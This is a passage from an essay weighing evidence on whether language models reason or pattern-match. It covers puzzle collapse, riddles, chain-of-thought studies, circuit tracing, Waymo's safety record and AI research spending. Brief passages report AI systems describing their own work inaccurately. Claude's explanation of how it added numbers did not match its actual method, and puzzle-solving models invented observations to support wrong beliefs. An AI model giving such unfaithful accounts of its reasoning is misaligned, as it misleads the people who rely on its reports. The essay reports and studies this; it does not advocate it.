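Utsho and colleagues expected a system that really reasons to get worse gradually as problems get harder, so they took a sudden collapse as evidence of pattern matching. The left-hand accuracy column above shows why that test is unreliable. A solver that follows the correct procedure but makes a mistake on 1% of moves also drops from 73% to 8% accuracy when three disks are added. They also counted an answer as a collapse if their software couldn't read it or the model ran out of room, which confuses formatting problems with reasoning failures.

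*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports results more favourable to the models. It tests whether they can work out which items are equivalent from a list of links between them. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning first, failed badly as the problems grew. Two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini, were wrong only about 1% of the time even at a problem size of 144. An older reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, made slightly more errors as the chains got longer, much as a careful person would.

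*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro still performed well on a block-stacking puzzle after the researchers disguised it. The length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan, as it would if the model were working through the blocks one by one. The paper's other main evidence is the reasoning text, which may not reflect how the model found its answer.

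In the most damaging Apple result, giving models the solution procedure made no difference. Being told the rules helped Claude Opus 5 greatly in the Witness games, which makes Bubeck's claim plausible. But those levels take far fewer than 255 moves, so the claim still needs a published test on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with many disks.

### Riddles without a trick

Besides changing a problem's difficulty, researchers can make an easy problem look like a familiar hard one. A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The traditional answer is that Friday is the horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that the question needs no trick answer. They gave 30 such pairs to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and tested 100 people on the same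 riddles.

| | Genuine riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

About 91% of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. They seem to have made these mistakes because they remembered the original riddles. Given the first 40% of an original riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it, and the more often they got the altered version wrong.

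None of the models used its reasoning mode, so the study is limited evidence about models that reason before answering. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, did include that mode, with mixed results. On questions that invite a false assumption, Claude Opus with reasoning did best, at 87%, while the much older GPT-4o Mini scored 7%. But on questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-4o Mini came first, with 73%, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning came last, with 47%.

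Reasoning models can also make the opposite mistake and stick to a rule where most people would drop it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models on arguments where textbook logic and common sense disagree. One example starts from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Textbook logic accepts this because the "if" part is false. Hardly anyone would accept it in conversation, but the four models almost always did. When models were told to judge by common sense, their answers moved only partly toward it.

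GPT-3 had rejected a valid inference on the grounds that the moon isn't made of green cheese. These models accept valid inferences even when the subject is absurd, behaviour that cveres said networks lacked. This is good evidence that training can make a network follow the form of an argument. The models were presumably also trained on many logic textbooks, and may have learned to treat any question containing "therefore" as a logic exercise. In that case, a learned pattern determines when they apply the rule, even if the rule itself is general.

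### Dots in place of thoughts

Quanta Magazine describes several experiments in which damaging a reasoning model's chain of thought harmed its answers less than one would expect if the model worked through the problem in that text.

In 2024 researchers at New York University replaced models' written steps with rows of dots and found that the dots could work just as well, though the models needed special training to use them. The team included William Merrill, whose theorems show how much written steps can add to what a transformer computes. Each extra dot gives the network another position at which to compute, so it can do more work at once. But a dot can't record an intermediate result for later steps to use, so dots shouldn't help a model track cups through a long list of shuffles.

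In 2025, Kambhampati's group trained models on a formal task with wrong or irrelevant reasoning steps in place of the correct ones, and accuracy did not fall. Models trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct answer. These models were built for one narrow task and may have learned to solve it without the written steps, preparation that a general-purpose model lacks when it faces a new problem.

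Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley studied larger models, also in 2025. On mathematics questions, 30% to 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote had hardly any effect on the answer, and the researchers could delete half the steps with little loss. This shows that the text contains a lot of padding, but the answer still depends on some of it, since the other 40% to 70% of the steps did matter. Some of the steps that had little effect may have been checks, which don't change an answer that is already right but are still part of careful work.

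Kambhampati's idea of "approximate retrieval" would explain such results. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. In his view, the words make the right continuation more likely but aren't the steps by which the model works it out. If he is right, irrelevant text should sometimes work as well as sensible text. Models should also break down on problems much longer than those they trained on, and better training should only change the length at which this happens.

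The prediction about irrelevant text has held for small models, and the collapse at eight disks fits the prediction about length. The results on the equivalence problems fit the hypothesis less well, because the newer reasoning models showed no breaking point in the range the researchers tried. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if a model learned a new rule from a page of instructions and applied it correctly at ten times the length of anything in its training. The hypothesis would gain support if changing an intermediate result in a model's reasoning on such a problem left the final answer unchanged.

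There is also evidence that models use the text to correct themselves. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that, on tasks that need step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from a failed step two to three times as often as ordinary models. On one logic test, though, ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher.

Longer reasoning can also entrench a mistake. *TuringSpace* (2026) had open models solve interactive visual puzzles like the ones websites use to block bots. In 68% of the attempts it analysed, the model formed its wrong belief within the first two steps. Models reached the right belief in only 6.5% of attempts, nearly always after the screen showed that the puzzle was already lost. The share of attempts in which a model invented observations to support its mistake rose with the length of its reasoning, from 58% for the shortest to 85% for the longest.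 Misreading the images may have caused many of the original errors, but it doesn't explain why longer reasoning led to more invented evidence.

### Sums, rhymes and street maps

Researchers can look inside the network instead of trusting the text it produces. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with simpler components whose meaning they could often identify, and traced how those components influenced one another. They then checked their findings by switching some of the components on or off in the original model.

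Researchers who examined how Claude adds 36 and 59 found two calculations running side by side. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, which always give a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it said it had carried the 1, imitating the explanation a schoolchild would give instead of describing the method it had used.

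The sum itself is harder to classify. Claude worked out 36 + 59 by combining an estimate with a reusable rule for the last digit, rather than by recalling a stored answer or using the school method. It had apparently memorised a small table of how last digits combine, which is correct for every sum. Schoolchildren also memorise single-digit sums before they learn to carry. The component that combines these last digits was also active when Claude worked out other things that depend on adding numbers with the same endings, such as the year a journal volume appeared.

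Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, its components for "rabbit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". Claude had chosen the rhyme in advance, which is planning on a very small scale. cveres's prediction concerned much longer plans, but the experiment refutes the idea that a model trained to predict the next word can plan only one word ahead. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, so successes like these may not be typical.

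A model can learn to imitate normal journeys without learning an accurate street map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan of MIT and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through New York. The models proposed legal turns nearly all the time, but when the researchers reconstructed the map those turns implied, it contained streets that don't exist and flyovers across other streets. Closing 1% of the streets, which forced the models to find detours, cut their accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

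These transformers were trained only on routes, so they are poor proxies for a language model that was also trained on text about cities. Those trained on random journeys formed more accurate maps than those trained on sensible ones. This matches the later result for LeCun's simulated arm, which learned its joint angles well only after exploring evenly. In both cases, the training examples determined whether the same technique produced a usable model of the world.

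In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models to play noughts and crosses, to see what reinforcement learning changes inside a network. Training raised the rate at which the models chose the best move from at most 8% to between 27% and 76%. The researchers then broke the network's activity down into simpler features. The activity clearly reflected whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, which are both plain from the prompt, but it hardly reflected threats or symmetry. When the researchers rotated or mirrored a board, the models picked the matching move only a little more than half the time. Drawing the board as a diagram instead of describing it in words cut the best model's accuracy from 73% to 44%.

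The models learned about equally well when training left out all the rotated and mirrored versions of the test boards, so they weren't just recalling positions. That result is harder to explain if they learned no rules. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, which puts little pressure on a network to learn strategy, and the largest of the three models had 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model. The study is a good warning that higher scores after reinforcement learning don't necessarily come from better strategy, but it is weak evidence about how GPT-6 Astra learns a hidden game.

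### People make the same kind of mistake

Psychologists have known for decades that irrelevant details often affect people's reasoning, but all these experiments are based on the assumption that real reasoning ignores such details. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models the same simple questions about everyday events.

Researchers asked people whether coffee on a table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, and 79% answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% did. People also found it easier to say where Chicago is after someone turns around than where a painting is, although turning around moves neither. Overall, they were right 71% of the time. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw their missed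 questions a second time, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the errors.

The models did worse on much the same questions as people did. Across question types, people's accuracy and the answers of one open model, Gemma 4 12B, had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and others responded to the relevant relation, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

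Human errors vary with the content of the question, so the parts of a network that track content were almost guaranteed to predict those errors better. But the model's accuracy also fell more when the content heads were turned off, which was not guaranteed. Gemma contained both kinds of information but relied mostly on content, which a strict reasoner would ignore.

People can reason, yet they also make errors that depend on content, so such errors don't prove that a system can't reason. They are better treated as evidence of how a system handled one question than of what it is capable of. The people who heated the stew can see their mistake when someone points it out. People use diagrams, written methods and years of schooling for arithmetic and formal logic because quick judgement isn't reliable enough. A chain of thought, a page of rules or a program in the harness may give the same help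 to a network that mostly matches patterns.

If much everyday human thought is pattern matching, a machine that matches patterns is closer to the mind than cveres supposed. That weakens cveres's case even if general intelligence has to work somewhat as the mind does. The failures with the kiwis and the cowboy still matter to a company that relies on a model, regardless of how people would have answered. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

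The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study avoided many of the mistakes people make. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and the errors they did make were less like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models have learned better patterns rather than more abstract rules, but they couldn't inspect the models to check. The companies that own the leading models could run the same test on them, and if switching off the heads for relations did the most harm, the improvement would have come from rules.

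## Driving, robots and learning from little experience

Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, LeCun replied to Elon Musk's post saying that superintelligence was here. In the reply, which NDTV quotes in full, LeCun pointed out that there is still no "level-5 autonomous driving", although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours and companies like Musk's have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do with no prior training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

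LeCun claims both that machines can't drive as people do and that they need far more experience to learn. Either could be true without the other. For example, a machine might need a thousand years of practice and then drive better than anyone. Investment would help in that case, because a company can buy practice by putting more cars on the road. It would help less if the machine still failed in situations that practice rarely includes.

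### What level 5 means

Engineers grade automated cars by how much they leave to a person. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, the US car insurers' research institute, explains the grades. At level 2, the car helps with the driving, but a person must always watch the road. At level 3, the person can stop watching in some conditions but must be ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no human supervision but works only under certain conditions, such as in a particular city. A level 5 car could drive itself under all conditions, but none exists.

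LeCun is therefore right about level 5, but that standard is stricter than the one we apply to a teenager with 20 hours of practice. Few parents would let that teenager drive over an icy mountain pass at night. One person who replied to him said that superhuman driverless cars already carry paying customers. This is true of level 4 cars, whose operators choose where the cars drive and can withdraw them from roads they handle badly.

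### Why rare situations are hard

Training reduces a network's average error, and a situation that almost never occurs has almost no effect on that average. Yet rare situations are common together. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event on the road, and each happens about once in 10 million miles. A company that has recorded a million miles will have examples of only about a tenth of these kinds, but its cars will meet one of the 10,000 about every 1,000 miles.

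Familiar things can also appear in unfamiliar combinations. In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus described a Tesla on autopilot that drove straight towards a worker carrying a stop sign until the driver intervened. He said the system could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but had not learned the two together. A thousand kinds of object make almost 500,000 pairs, so no company can collect examples of them all. Someone who knows what a stop sign is for can understand one carried by a worker without having seen that before. cveres made the same point about Python's grammar, where a rule covers cases that no example does.

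Companies respond by creating rare events. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has staged speeding motorcyclists and cars flipping over on private test tracks, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025). Its software has also driven billions of miles in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the other cars don't react to the software. In the company's newer simulations they do, so the software can learn by reinforcement from the consequences of swerving or braking. This helps with any event that the simulator can produce realistically.

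### The forecasts of 2022 and what the money bought

In 2022 Marcus listed driverless cars among the products that companies had shown off but never delivered. He expected investment to dry up if AI could not learn to cope with unusual cases. In 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he put spending on autonomous driving at over $100 billion and wrote that there was still no commercial rollout. That figure is a rough total for the whole industry, including companies that gave up. His claim about rollout was too strong, since Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022.

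Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404.

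These are the company's own figures, but the insurers' institute reached a similar result. Its researchers studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate of these reportable crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers.

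Neither comparison shows how Waymo would do against a sober, attentive driver, because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds make injuries less likely. Waymo adjusts its own figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and differences like these probably can't account for a gap of 80%. Heavy investment has therefore produced a machine that drives more safely than the average person on ordinary city streets. Marcus was right to worry about unusual cases, though his forecast about delivery was wrong.

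### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers excludes freeways, where the company began carrying public passengers in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said at the time that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo stopped freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, and began to return to the freeways on 25 June, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

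The update did not solve the problem. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 more cars entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October onward. Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had tightened its limits to prevent this. According to Waymo, none of the 11 cars hit anything or hurt anyone. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and that the company suspended freeway rides everywhere.

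In May Waymo said that its cars pass construction zones safely more than 10,000 times a day (SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026)). At that rate, they encountered about 400,000 zones in the 40 days to 9 November and mishandled about one in 36,000. But most of those zones were probably on city streets, so the failure rate for closed freeway lanes must be much higher.

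Roadworks are common enough that developers would have thought to simulate them. In the recall report, Waymo said the earlier failures happened because the software sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. More training images of roadworks might fix the first problem, but the second is a mistake about which consideration matters more, and a person would rarely need practice to avoid it.

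A crash in May is closer to what LeCun has in mind. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports Waymo's finding that the software did not reliably keep following an instruction once the person who gave it was out of sight. The car had recognised the gesture but did not apply the rule that "stop" lasts until the officer says otherwise. Waymo knows of only one crash with this cause.

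### What else is in the car

Waymo's record depends on more than what a neural network can learn. Besides cameras, each car has radar, a detailed map made in advance, and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Remote staff can help when the software's confidence is low.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving software with several parts. A fast network combines the sensor readings, and a slower one, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the slower network can suggest turning round even if the lane beside it is clear. Other learned components predict what nearby road users will do and propose a path. A separate layer then checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it.

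Marcus could fairly call this a hybrid system. Believers in scale can point out that Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with a few large networks, after finding that data worked better than "brittle human priors". The checking layer also uses learned components. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that better AI alone isn't enough, since even the best models hallucinate and a car has no refresh button. Waymo's competitors rely more on single networks, so he has an interest in calling that approach risky.

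In September, three computer scientists tested how well leading general-purpose models could drive without all this equipment. They connected the models to a Toyota Corolla and had them drive a course marked out in a car park, with a person's foot over the brake. *Scientists Download Frontier AI Model Into Self-Driving Car Let It Loose* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that most attempts failed before the first corner, usually because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, taking five minutes to cover less than 500 feet, or about one mile per hour. This was very poor driving from a model that learned hidden games in fewer moves than most people, although a person's first five minutes at the wheel can look similar.

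### Robots in a factory and in simulation

Robots have improved too, though in narrower conditions than those on a city street. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a factory, where the parts and the task are known in advance. If the figure applies to each part, a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would fail on 20, which someone would have to deal with.

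In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. This is surprisingly good for a general-purpose language model, and it is evidence against the idea that such models can handle only words and code. But a simulation never reproduces friction, wear and clumsy contact exactly, so the success rate on a real robot could well be lower.

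Neither result comes close to the 8-year-old in LeCun's example, who can clear a table in a house they have never visited. But LeCun's phrase "no prior training" is unfair, since the child has had eight years of practice using their hands.

### Twenty hours and 271 million miles

Someone raised the same objection about driving, replying to LeCun that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". LeCun puts driving practice at 20 hours, while Florida requires 50 supervised hours, according to Transformer. The table gives rough numbers, assuming that people are awake for 16 hours a day and that Waymo's cars average 20 miles per hour.

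| Experience | Hours | Waymo's driverless hours as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's estimate for learning to drive | 20 | about 680,000 |
| Supervised practice required in Florida | 50 | about 270,000 |
| Every waking hour to the age of 17 | about 100,000 | about 140 |
| Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 | about 13.6 million | 1 |

Counting the teenager's whole life closes most, but not all, of the gap in experience. Counting simulated driving widens it again, because every billion miles adds 50 million hours at the same speed.

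On the other hand, Waymo did not need all those miles to learn. Its cars were already safer than the average driver in data that ended in 2024, after about 50 million driverless miles, and most of its driving since then has been ordinary business. A company also has to drive a huge distance just to prove that its cars are safe. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, or one in almost 5 million miles. Even a car with no such crashes would need to drive about 14 million miles before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than a human driver. A teenager only has to pass a short test, which doesn't require being safer than the average driver.

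LeCun would accept much of the point about prior learning, because it is part of his own case. At a conference in Paris in July, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Hardly any of a teenager's 100,000 hours involve driving, but in that time the teenager learns what cones are for, how heavy things move and what an officer's raised hand means. Unlike language models, people carry over what they learned elsewhere. The models have read far more about driving than any teenager, but most of those in the car park still couldn't get round the first corner.

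Waymo uses a network trained with Gemini because general knowledge helps with scenes that its driving data hardly contains, such as the burning vehicle. Given the objection, LeCun's claim about efficiency therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that today's systems can transfer knowledge to driving but do it much less well than people.

### What result would answer LeCun

To refute the claim that machines can't do the task, a company would need a car that could go wherever a licensed driver reasonably would, without a premade map or a remote helper, and crash no more often than people do. A return to the freeways would not be enough, because Waymo would still choose the conditions.

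The claim about experience needs a different test, which researchers could run without waiting for level 5. They could train a system on anything except driving practice. Video filmed from a passenger seat would be allowed, because teenagers have spent years as passengers. The system would then get 50 hours at the controls, including simulated hours, and be compared with newly licensed drivers on a course new to both, with closed lanes, badly placed cones and an officer who disappears behind a lorry. If the system did as well as the new drivers, LeCun would be wrong about how much experience machines need. If it did so using the kind of world model that AMI Labs is developing, he would still be right that language models were the wrong approach.

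A company could also publish how much new driving its software needs before it is safe in each additional city. Waymo operates in 15 cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. If the fifteenth city took a small fraction of the practice that the first did, the investment would be producing knowledge of driving in general, whereas if each city took about as much practice as the one before, it would be producing knowledge of individual cities.

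## Does more spending bring new ideas, and how soon?

Waymo spent money on driving practice, which improved its cars' driving. Noah's reply to cveres depends on spending also producing new ideas. That is harder, because a company can decide how many miles its cars drive but not when someone will think of something new.

### Where the money goes

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to company guidance added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This is about three times what they spent two years earlier (IBTimes Australia, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, 2026). Some of it pays for warehouses and offices, but most goes to AI. Amazon (2026) told investors that the rise in its purchases of property and equipment "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence".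 Meta (2026) expected in July to spend $130 billion to $145 billion, and has since raised the lower figure by $5 billion.

cveres predicted that funding would probably shrink once the enthusiasm died down. So far neither has happened, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. They can't keep up this growth from their own earnings, though. With Oracle included, capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 came to $556.9 billion, while the companies' businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash, according to Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*. Further growth depends on lenders and shareholders, or on AI earning much more.

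Much of this money pays for serving customers rather than research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts OpenAI's 2025 computing bill at $16.3 billion, with about half spent on running its models for users and half on research and development, which includes training the next model.

The amount going to methods other than language models is even harder to estimate. Stanford HAI counts $344.7 billion of private investment in AI companies in 2025, including $170.9 billion in generative AI, but it sorts the rest by business area, not method. A medical or defence start-up in the other half may well use a language model. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, Flapping Airplanes and World Labs have together raised about $3.3 billion, which gives a rough lower bound. That is less than half a percent of what the four large companies plan to spend in 2026. The true share must be higher, because the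 large companies also study alternatives.

### Thinking machines by 1980

AI research has had both funding and a forecast timescale before. In 1960, Licklider reported an Air Force estimate that machines capable of much military thinking were at least 20 years away. Two years later he became the first head of the computing office at ARPA, the US defence research agency, where he could fund work on such machines. The office supported AI groups at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon, as well as time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once.

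The AI programs disappointed their funders. In 1966 a government committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and most of the funding ended. In the 1970s ARPA funded speech recognition research for five years. The best system, Harpy, understood about 1,000 words, but only in sentences that followed a very restricted grammar. ARPA did not continue the work.

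A larger budget would not have helped much. Many of these programs searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve, so a thousand times as much computing power lets a program look only three steps further ahead. The programs also lacked the everyday knowledge needed to rule out bad options.

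The spending did produce important ideas, but not the ones in the forecast. Licklider's office later funded the ARPANET, from which the internet grew. During the Gulf War, about a decade after the estimated date, the US military used a planning program called DART to schedule transport. ARPA's director at the time later said that DART had repaid 30 years of spending on AI. It helped human planners rather than replacing them, which is closer to what Licklider had proposed than to what the Air Force had expected.

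### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build computers that reason by logic. Programmers would write facts and rules, and many processors working at once would draw conclusions from them. The ministry spent about $400 million, hoping for machines that could translate, understand speech and give expert advice.

The researchers built the machines and a logic programming language to run on them. But ordinary processors improved so quickly that the special hardware lost most of its advantage, and hardly anyone outside the project had programs for it. Faster inference also didn't solve the main difficulty, which was that people still had to write down the knowledge the machine would reason from. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

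This failure is a problem for cveres's view, because Japan paid for the explicit symbols that cveres thought networks lacked. It is also a problem for Noah's. The ministry had plenty of money and was looking for a new kind of computer, but the project kept to the direction it chose in 1982 and missed backpropagation, the idea that mattered most. A few academics, including Hinton, published the work that made backpropagation popular in 1986, and deep learning grew out of that much cheaper research.

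Two failures are too few to show how often such spending fails, and people remember these two because they were spectacular. The search for new ideas is also less centralised today, as the founders of the four start-ups do not share a plan. The start-ups raised $3.3 billion, more than three times the cost of the Fifth Generation project after adjusting for inflation.

### Doubling the effort to stand still

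Economists have measured what happens when a field keeps spending more on research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues write

growth = research productivity × research effort,

where growth is the yearly percentage improvement in whatever the researchers are working on. Suppose 1,000 engineers make chips 35% better each year, so that each contributes 0.035 percentage points. If the company doubles its staff to 2,000 while productivity halves to 0.0175 points per engineer, chips still improve by 35% a year. The company pays twice as much for the same rate of progress.

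Bloom and colleagues calculated that continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip about every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

The extra money was still useful, since growth in the example would have fallen to 17.5% without the second thousand engineers. But progress comes to depend on budgets that keep rising, which is a risk for AI now that the largest funders spend more than their businesses bring in.

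The equation describes the rate of progress in a known direction, so a funder cannot use it to estimate how long finding a new direction will take. Chip engineers knew what they were trying to improve and could measure their progress, but cveres thought nobody knew which direction would lead to general intelligence.

### How fast AI methods improve

For AI, researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same result. The estimates differ widely because they measure different things.

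| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training needed to predict text equally well, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training needed for the same score on a scale that merges many benchmarks | about 6 times |
| MIRI (2025) | Least training needed to match a level that some model has already reached, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

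*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, gives the highest estimate, partly because it covers catching up. Catching up is easier than doing something first, because the developer already knows it is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers. The lower estimates are more relevant to new ideas.

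Threefold yearly gains compound to about 20,000-fold over nine years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) attributes a factor of about 7 to the transformer. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate, or about a fifth of the nine years' progress. By this estimate, most of the improvement came from other changes, many of them small, and a company can get more of those by hiring more people.

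*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on that conclusion. The researchers removed individual improvements from small models to measure how much each contributed. Even after adding estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. They then compared the transformer at increasing scale with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extended to the largest models, this growing advantage explains most of the overall gain, so one big idea, the transformer, may have mattered more than all the small ones together.

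*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the same effect with invented numbers. A new design might be 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. A university group that could afford only the small run would see a 10% gain and might drop the idea.

This is a better economic argument for Noah than the size of the budgets alone. If some ideas work only at scale, only well-funded organisations can find out which. But it also means that some of what people call algorithmic progress is the effect of money. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well, so efficiency seems to have risen by a factor of 3.3. On the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations, the new methods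 would have matched what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of only 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

### An idea that paid off within two years

Reasoning models are the best example so far of a change in method that made a large difference after the 2022 exchange. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures for comparison in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before further training, so lower is better. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives the numbers for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

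| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, yet it scored well below the reasoning models o1 and o3. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its own version of the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, versus 6 for models that do not reason. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o1 in seven months, a step that would have taken about two and a half years at the slower rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes the speedup to reasoning models.

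OpenAI released the first of these models 23 months after Noah wrote that research organisations would look at other ideas. Neither reinforcement learning nor the chain of thought was new in October 2022, but combining them on a large scale was, and it took a company with a large budget to do it. cveres could also say that the result is still deep learning, but Noah never said that the next idea had to be something else.

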